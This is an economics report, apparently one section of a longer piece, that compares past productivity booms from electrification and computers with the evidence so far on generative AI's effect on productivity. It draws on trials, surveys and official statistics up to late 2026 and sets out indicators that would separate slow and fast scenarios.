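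Electricity explains only part of the surge in productivity. The United States closed its borders to most European immigrants after 1914, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers had a strong reason to use workers better, and they kept workers for longer. David and Wright think the surge came from this change in the labour market and electrification together. The evidence for a large role for electricity is that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, and that output per unit of capital rose most where electric motors had spread furthest.

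The surge was also much smaller outside factories. TFP rose by 76 percent over the decade in manufacturing but by 22 percent, or about 2 percent a year, in the private economy as a whole.

### Solow's paradox

In 1987 Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American companies had spent heavily on computers since the 1970s, yet productivity was growing more slowly than before.

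Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, argued in 1994 that people had simply expected too much. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, give the figures for the early 1990s. The stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of income. In growth accounting, its contribution was therefore

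0.014 × 17% = 0.24 percentage points a year

Computers were everywhere, but they were still a tiny part of the economy's capital.

Computer prices had been falling by 15 percent a year, but after 1995 they began to fall by 28 percent a year. By 1999 businesses were buying more than four times as much computing equipment as in 1995, after adjusting for its quality. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s to almost 2.7 percent in the second half.

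### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise productivity both where they are made and where they are used. A chip factory that makes better chips from the same labour and materials has higher total factor productivity (TFP). An insurance company that buys those chips gives its staff more capital to work with. This raises output per hour, but it raises TFP only if the company gains more from the chips than it pays for them.

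Oliner and Sichel estimate that using information technology accounted for almost half a percentage point of the speed-up, and making computers and the chips inside them for about a quarter of a point. Together they made up about two-thirds of it. Most of the rest came from faster TFP growth in other industries.

A quarter of a point is a lot for such a small industry, but the industry's productivity grew very fast. Robert Gordon, an economist known for his doubts about computers, reports that they made up 0.9 percent of business output before 1995 and that their makers' productivity grew by 25 percent a year. This added 0.23 points to growth in the whole business sector. After 1995, computers made up 1.5 percent of output and productivity grew by 35 percent a year, which added 0.53 points.

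Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, found a similar speed-up using a broader measure of output. More capital per hour of work added 0.49 percentage points to growth in output per hour, and faster TFP growth added 0.63, while slower improvement in workers' skills subtracted 0.12. They traced much of the TFP gain to the industries that make computers, chips and other high-technology equipment. Finance and other services bought large amounts of this equipment but still had slow productivity growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh therefore saw little sign of benefits spilling over to users, though they warned that the output of services is hard to measure.

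Gordon went further. He attributed part of the faster growth to the temporary effect of a boom, and concluded that computer manufacturing explained all of the improvement in the underlying trend. But productivity kept growing quickly through the recession of 2001, which was evidence against his view.

The estimates for users also have a weakness, which is that nobody observed what computers earned. Oliner and Sichel assume that every kind of capital brings its owner the same net return, so a personal computer that lost 64 percent of its value in a year must have earned 68 percent of that value. If companies had wasted much of the money, this method would still show computers raising output. But the error would have lowered measured TFP growth elsewhere in the economy, and that growth rose, so large-scale waste seems unlikely.

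Where hardware is made matters more for AI than it did in the 1990s, because the United States now imports most of its computers. Much of the gain from making AI chips more efficiently will therefore appear in the statistics of Taiwan and other producers. American companies benefit mainly as users, and as designers of chips and AI models.

### The boost fades

US output per hour grew by 1.6 percent a year before 1995, 3.2 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 1.7 percent after that, according to slides by Sichel. The nine years of faster growth left productivity about 15 percent higher than it would have been at the pre-1995 rate.

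The slowdown in productivity growth began before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis does not explain it. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that the slowdown was in industries that make information technology or use it heavily, as one would expect if an exceptional boost had ended. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) found that information technology still contributed significantly to growth after 2004, but without the extra boost it had provided earlier.

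Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected in 2008 that productivity would grow by about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew much more slowly. Others hoped for a second period of faster growth. Syverson (2013), in *Will history repeat itself?*, pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed partway through electrification, at about the same stage, and then sped up again. There was no such recovery in the 2010s.

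### Does buying equipment cause growth?

In 1991 J. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers compared countries' growth from 1960 to 1985. They found that each additional 1 percent of GDP invested in machinery and equipment was associated with about a third of a percentage point more growth a year. Buildings and other investment had a much weaker connection with growth. If the relationship were causal, equipment would return about 30 percent a year to society, far more than its owners usually earn. The extra spending on US data centres, 1.3 percent of GDP, would then add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

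But countries that expect to grow quickly also have good reason to buy machines. De Long and Summers replied that if growth were driving demand for equipment, it should be expensive in fast-growing countries, but it was cheap. However, cheap equipment may itself be a sign of open trade and sensible government, which help growth in other ways. In 1994 Alan Auerbach, Kevin Hassett and Stephen Oliner found that the results for rich countries fitted the ordinary Solow model, with no unusual return to equipment. Magnus Blomström, Robert Lipsey and Mario Zejan reported in 1996 that fast growth tended to come before high investment rather than after it. The 0.4 points is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

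In a 1997 study, Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell used US data rather than comparisons between countries. After the Second World War, the price of US equipment, adjusted for quality, fell by about 3 percent a year relative to consumer goods, so each dollar saved bought more and more machinery. In their model, this accounts for about 60 percent of the growth in output per hour.

That is much more than the usual accounts attribute to equipment, partly because the three economists, like Jones, count the investment that technology brings about as part of technology's contribution. Jorgenson and Stiroh object to treating all output as one good and prefer to measure computers and consumer goods separately, because their prices move so differently. Either way, the result applies to equipment that keeps getting cheaper for its quality. Buying many machines of constant quality would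 lead to diminishing returns, as in Solow's model.

### The productivity J-curve

Companies spend money on reorganising long before they see a return, and statisticians don't count most of that spending as investment. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this distorts productivity figures. When a company buys a server, the national accounts record an investment. When its staff spend a year redesigning how the company works, the accounts record their wages but not the asset they have created.

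Take a company with 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and reorganise the company around new software. Each year's work creates an asset worth $1 million, which adds $200,000 to output every year from then on.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per worker (year 1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.0 million | 100 |
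| 2 | 10 | $9.0 million | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | $9.2 million | 92 |
| 4 | 0 | $10.4 million | 104 |

In year 2 the company produces as much as before, but a tenth of its output is an asset that nobody counts, so its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In year 4 its measured productivity rises by 13 percent, but only because it is earning a return on what it built earlier. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, roughly like a letter J.

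For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive

error in TFP growth = h × (growth of hidden capital − growth of hidden investment)

Suppose h, hidden investment as a share of output, is 4 percent. If hidden investment grows by 30 percent a year while the stock of hidden capital grows by 10 percent, official TFP growth is 0.8 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 5 percent while the stock grows by 15 percent, official TFP growth is 0.4 percentage points too high. When the two grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large hidden investment is.

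To estimate hidden capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare companies' market values with the value of their measurable assets. Each dollar of accumulated research spending goes with about $1.90 to $3.00 of market value, depending on what else they control for, and they attribute the excess over one dollar to hidden assets. An earlier study found that each dollar of computers went with as much as $12 of market value, with a wide margin of error. After allowing for hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US TFP 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017.

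These corrections are large, but they do little to explain why growth slowed after 2004. The correction adds an average of about 0.25 points a year from 1961, when the data begin, to 2004, and 0.3 points a year afterwards, while growth in output per hour slowed by 1.5 points. The method also assumes that share prices are right and that markets are competitive. If a company is valuable because it has a monopoly, or because investors are too optimistic, the method counts that value as hidden capital.

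Even without the stock market evidence, it is plausible that adopting a new technology has large upfront costs, though economists dispute their size. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated in 1999 that the disruption from installing computers had reduced growth by more than the computers added to it in every period since the mid-1970s. In his model, computers would add about half a percentage point a year to growth once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he exaggerated the disruption, because much of the cost of training and support never goes away.

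### Would AI follow the same path?

| Technology | Early use | Main measured gain | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1830 | By 1890 | GDP about 5 to 33% higher |
| Electric motors in factories | 1883 | 1919–1929 | Manufacturing TFP growth up from under 1% to over 5% a year |
| Computers built on microprocessors | 1971 | 1995–2004 | Growth in output per hour up from 1.6% to 3.2% a year |

In these three cases, a major technology took 25 to 40 years to produce its largest gains, then added one or two percentage points to productivity growth across the whole economy for about a decade. If AI followed the same pattern, that would fit the slower forecasts and rule out the faster ones. But three cases are a small sample, and AI might need fewer people than the earlier technologies did to operate it and work out how to use it.

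The first difference could make the gains larger. Even in the late 1990s, computer hardware earned only about 1.7 percent of business income, so very rapid growth in computing added about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth. Labour earns around 60 percent of income. If AI systems did enough of workers' current work to earn 10 percent of all income, and their number grew by 30 percent a year, they would add 3 points a year. At 30 percent of income, they would add 9. Information technology's share of income has fallen since about 2000, so a sustained rise as AI became cheaper would be a sign that AI differs from earlier waves of technology.

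AI could also shorten the delay by doing some of the work of adoption, such as writing software, redesigning procedures and training staff. If it did half the reorganisation in the example above, measured output would fall by 5 percent instead of 10. Most offices already have the computers and networks that AI runs on, whereas a factory owner in 1900 often had no affordable supply of electricity.

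Electrification was slow mostly because factory owners were still making money from their old factories. Engineers knew by the 1890s what was wrong with shafts and belts, so better advice from AI would not have changed the owners' decision to wait. Existing equipment will delay the adoption of AI least in work that consists mainly of software and documents, where there is little to write off. The delay will be longer in hospitals, warehouses and factories, whose buildings and machines last for decades and were laid out for people.

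## What AI has done for productivity so far

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so economists have about four years of data on generative AI, which produces text, code and other content. Electric motors and computers had done little for measured productivity four years after their introduction. In trials, AI often helps people finish particular tasks much faster. The gains are smaller for whole jobs and companies, and hard to find in national statistics.

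### Trials of single tasks

Some of the best-known workplace studies found clear gains. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies. In results published in 2025, agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and less experienced agents gained most. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined randomised trials of 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Those who could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, completed 26 percent more tasks, though the margin of error was wide.

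In early 2025, by contrast, METR found that AI slowed down experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The 16 programmers listed 246 tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20 percent. AI tools have since improved so much that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

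A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new participants finished them 4 percent faster. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some programmers. In the remaining data, AI saved about 12 percent of the time on tasks that programmers had expected it to speed up a lot, twice the average saving.

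METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial was a small pilot. Nobody worked without AI, so it measures the newer model's improvement over the older one rather than the total benefit of AI.

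Estimates without a comparison group are much higher. In a spring 2026 survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI had doubled the value of their work, up from a gain of 30 percent a year earlier. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest answers of any group. Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and judge how long each task would have taken without AI. Claude estimated that AI had cut the time by 80 percent. That figure leaves out the time people later spend checking and correcting the answers.

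### Why jobs speed up less than tasks

People give AI the tasks it does best, so a large time saving on those tasks can be a small saving overall. METR (2026) used an AI model to review 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code, a programming tool, and estimated that the work would have taken them 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. A person who did a tenth of their job 13 times as fast would save only about 9 percent of their working time.

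A randomised trial by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025) measured how much time AI saved across a whole working week. The researchers gave some of 7,137 office workers at 66 companies an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. Those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of other work people did.

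Other stages of the work can also limit output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which programmers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release nearly as much additional software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. This is the bottleneck effect from the task models occurring within a single team. Trials that count lines of code or finished tasks will therefore overstate what an employer gains.

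### What companies report

Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI depend greatly on the survey method. Stanford University put the share at 78 percent in 2024, a figure cited in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026). The US Census Bureau, which asks businesses of every size whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, put it at only about a quarter in late 2026. Larger companies are more likely to say yes, as Soto and colleagues note, but most businesses are small.

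Individuals have taken up AI faster. Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that nearly 40 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used it by late 2024, and Wells gives 55 percent for August 2025. Both figures include people who use AI only at home.

Most companies that have adopted AI do not use it much. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among American companies as widespread but shallow. In a 2026 survey of executives in four countries, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that respondents used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 80 percent of the companies reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The surveyed companies expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three.

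The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed report gains, but the gains the researchers can measure are smaller than those the executives perceive, much as in METR's first trial. Companies also seem to benefit more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. Some of this benefit may not help the economy as a whole, since a company can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival.

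Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't is difficult, because productive companies tend to adopt new technology first. In a 2026 study of European companies, Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues addressed this by predicting each company's use of AI from that of similar American companies. They estimate that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent on average. If companies that produce a third of all output gained that much, the economy's productivity would rise by 1.3 percent.

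AI appears to have lowered productivity and profits at American factories in the short run, according to data on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 that Kristina McElheran and colleagues collected with the Census Bureau. The losses were mostly at older businesses, where about a third of the loss came from giving up established ways of managing production. Businesses that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, which fits the productivity J-curve. But that comparison includes only businesses that survived, so it may overstate the later gains. The study also covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT, and a chatbot disrupts an office much less than new machinery disrupts a production line.

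The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports early signs of benefits from AI at a small number of large companies outside the technology industry. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies are mentioning AI more often when they discuss productivity with investors, though executives have a reason to tell shareholders that their spending is paying off.

### US productivity is growing faster

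Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau revised this one up from an initial 3.6 percent. Growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. The recent rate is high for this century but close to the 2.2 percent average since 1947.

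Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, divides the growth of the whole business sector among its sources. The table's figures are in percentage points a year. The figures for workforce skills, and the earlier figure for investment, are approximate and derived from the others.

| | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital and heavier use of capital and labour | 0.7 | 1.3 |
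| Workforce skills and experience | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Only about a fifth of the increase came from TFP, where gains from using AI well should appear. In the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, TFP grew by 2 percent a year. AI may still account for some of the contribution from capital, which includes the servers in new data centres.

The timing also points to other causes. Productivity growth sped up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when AI investment was still small, and has averaged about 2.2 percent a year since then (Syverson 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). Americans had started many new businesses and changed jobs unusually often as the pandemic eased, which Syverson notes fits the timing of the acceleration. New businesses and better-matched workers can raise productivity for several years.

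Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve likewise conclude that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They describe AI's effect on overall productivity growth as small so far but expect large and lasting effects eventually. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

### The case that AI is already visible

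Even if the early cause was something else, AI may have contributed later, and some industry data suggest that it did. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in software, media, telecoms and related businesses has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than before, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. An effect should appear first in these businesses because they adopted AI early and employ many programmers.

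Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, according to *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed bulletin by Çakır Melek and Miller (2026). They write that the period since late 2022 looks less like the 2010s than like the start of stronger productivity growth.

The same data also give reasons to doubt that AI caused the pickup in productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller find that a few industries produced most of the pickup and that AI adoption explains little of it. Li finds that professional services contributed more to national growth in 2024–25 than before the pandemic, but that information, finance and education did not, even though they are among the heaviest users of AI. Soto and colleagues find that the industries most exposed to AI have faster productivity growth, but that this pattern has changed little over time, so it may have nothing to do with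 AI.

The strong figures for the information sector and its unchanged contribution to national growth may both be correct, because the studies compare different periods and a sector's contribution also depends on its size. Information businesses produce about 5 or 6 percent of US output, so if AI raised their productivity growth by 5 percentage points, national growth would rise by at most about 0.3 points. Technology companies also laid off many people in 2022 and 2023 after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those layoffs would raise output per hour even without AI.

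In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026), economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, estimate AI's effect from industry accounts. In their main model, AI raises productivity, but an alternative model gives less robust results. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise what the economy can produce, with signs visible "if you squint". On this evidence, AI has probably raised productivity in software and professional services, but it has not caused most of the national pickup in productivity.

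### A rough estimate of the total gain

The results from tasks and jobs are another check on the national figures. Suppose 40 percent of workers use AI regularly, their pay and hours are average, and AI saves them 5 percent of their time, as in the trial of office workers. AI then saves 2 percent of all working hours.

If people use that time to produce more with the same buildings and machines, output rises by the time saved multiplied by the labour share. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put that share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The gain is therefore

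0.40 × 0.05 × 0.527 = 0.011

or about 1.1 percent. The table varies the first two numbers.

| Workers who use AI regularly | Time saved by users | Share of all hours saved | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 5% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 15% | 6% | 3.2% |

These are gains in the level of output since AI arrived, so they should be compared with growth over several years. From early 2023 to mid-2026, output per hour grew by one percentage point a year more than in 2005–2022, which left it about 3.2 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. The gain in the middle row would account for about a third of that 3.2 percent. The gain in the bottom row would account for all of it, with no contribution from new businesses, investment or heavier use of existing capital, so the average time saved is probably well below 15 percent.

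Starting from the share of work that involves AI gives a lower figure. Korinek and colleagues estimated that share at 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Even if AI saved 80 percent of the time on that work, as Claude's estimate suggests, output would rise by only 0.6 percent.

The St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024. Fortune (2026) compares this with total productivity growth of 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024. Over those two years, productivity rose only about 0.9 percent more than it would have at the 2007–2019 rate. If the estimate is right, productivity growth from all other sources must have slowed slightly. The estimate seems more likely to be too high, perhaps because employees used some of the saved time to work at an easier pace or because other stages of production limited the gain in output.

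### What GDP does not count

AI may also have benefits that GDP misses, because GDP leaves out almost everything people do for themselves at home. If 100 million Americans each saved an hour a week on chores such as planning meals or filling in forms, and valued their time at $15 an hour, the uncounted benefit would be worth $78 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. GDP could even fall. A person who uses a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $200 is no worse off, but total spending is $200 lower.

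Falling prices can also distort measured output. Statisticians often measure the output of a service by dividing customers' spending on it by a price index. Suppose a law firm uses AI to cut the price of a contract review from $1,000 to $600 and does as many reviews as before. Measured output stays the same if the index records the lower price, but falls by 40 percent if it doesn't. Statisticians can miss improvements in quality too. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription adds the same amount to GDP after the chatbot becomes far more capable, unless statisticians adjust for the improvement.

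The J-curve effect may also hide some gains. If employees now spend 1 percent of their hours learning to use AI and redesigning their work, measured output is about 0.5 percent lower, which could hide around half of the gain in the middle row of the table.

Official statistics measured free services, quality and training poorly long before AI. They understate productivity growth only if these gaps are growing. The gaps probably are growing, given how quickly people have taken up AI, but nobody has measured by how much. The examples here amount to tenths of a percent of GDP, so they could hide a small gain but not a boom.

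### Why slow and fast scenarios look alike now

In the Anthropic scenarios, almost all of the difference between modest, substantial and extreme change comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's muted effect on the labour market so far is consistent with the effects staying small or with the economy being at the very beginning of a much larger change, and the same is true of AI's effect on productivity.

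Suppose AI has raised output by 0.5 percent so far. On a slow path it adds another 0.2 percentage points every year, while on a fast path its contribution doubles every year.

| Years from now | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 8% |

After a year the two paths are only 0.3 percentage points apart, which is no larger than an ordinary revision. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the bureau raised it to 2.4 percent about a month later. By the fourth year the difference would be obvious. Today's small effects are therefore good evidence against forecasts of a boom by 2026, but weak evidence about 2030.

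Some figures would separate the paths sooner than GDP.

| Figure | Latest reading | What would point to a faster path |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% in mid-2026 | More than about 3% by mid-2027 |
| Growth of TFP | 0.7% a year since 2023 | 2% a year or more, as in 1996–2004 |
| Growth of output per hour | 2.4% over the past year | More than 3.3% for several years, the rate in 1996–2004 |
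| Productivity in industries with high and low exposure to AI | A steady gap | A widening gap |

The share of work done with AI should give the earliest signal. To reach the levels that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030, it must grow about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one. At those steady rates, the share would be 1.9, 2.6 or 3.4 percent by mid-2027. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, with early growth faster than average, so a single high reading would not prove much.

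The TFP figure can rise because companies are working their staff and machines harder, so a busy year can be mistaken for better technology. The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly series that adjusts for this.

Better trials would help too, especially if they measured finished products instead of tasks. If programmers with AI released twice as much useful software, not just twice as much code, the bottlenecks inside companies would be easing. A falling labour share is harder to interpret, because it would fall sharply in the extreme scenario but has already reached a record low while AI does very little of the country's work.
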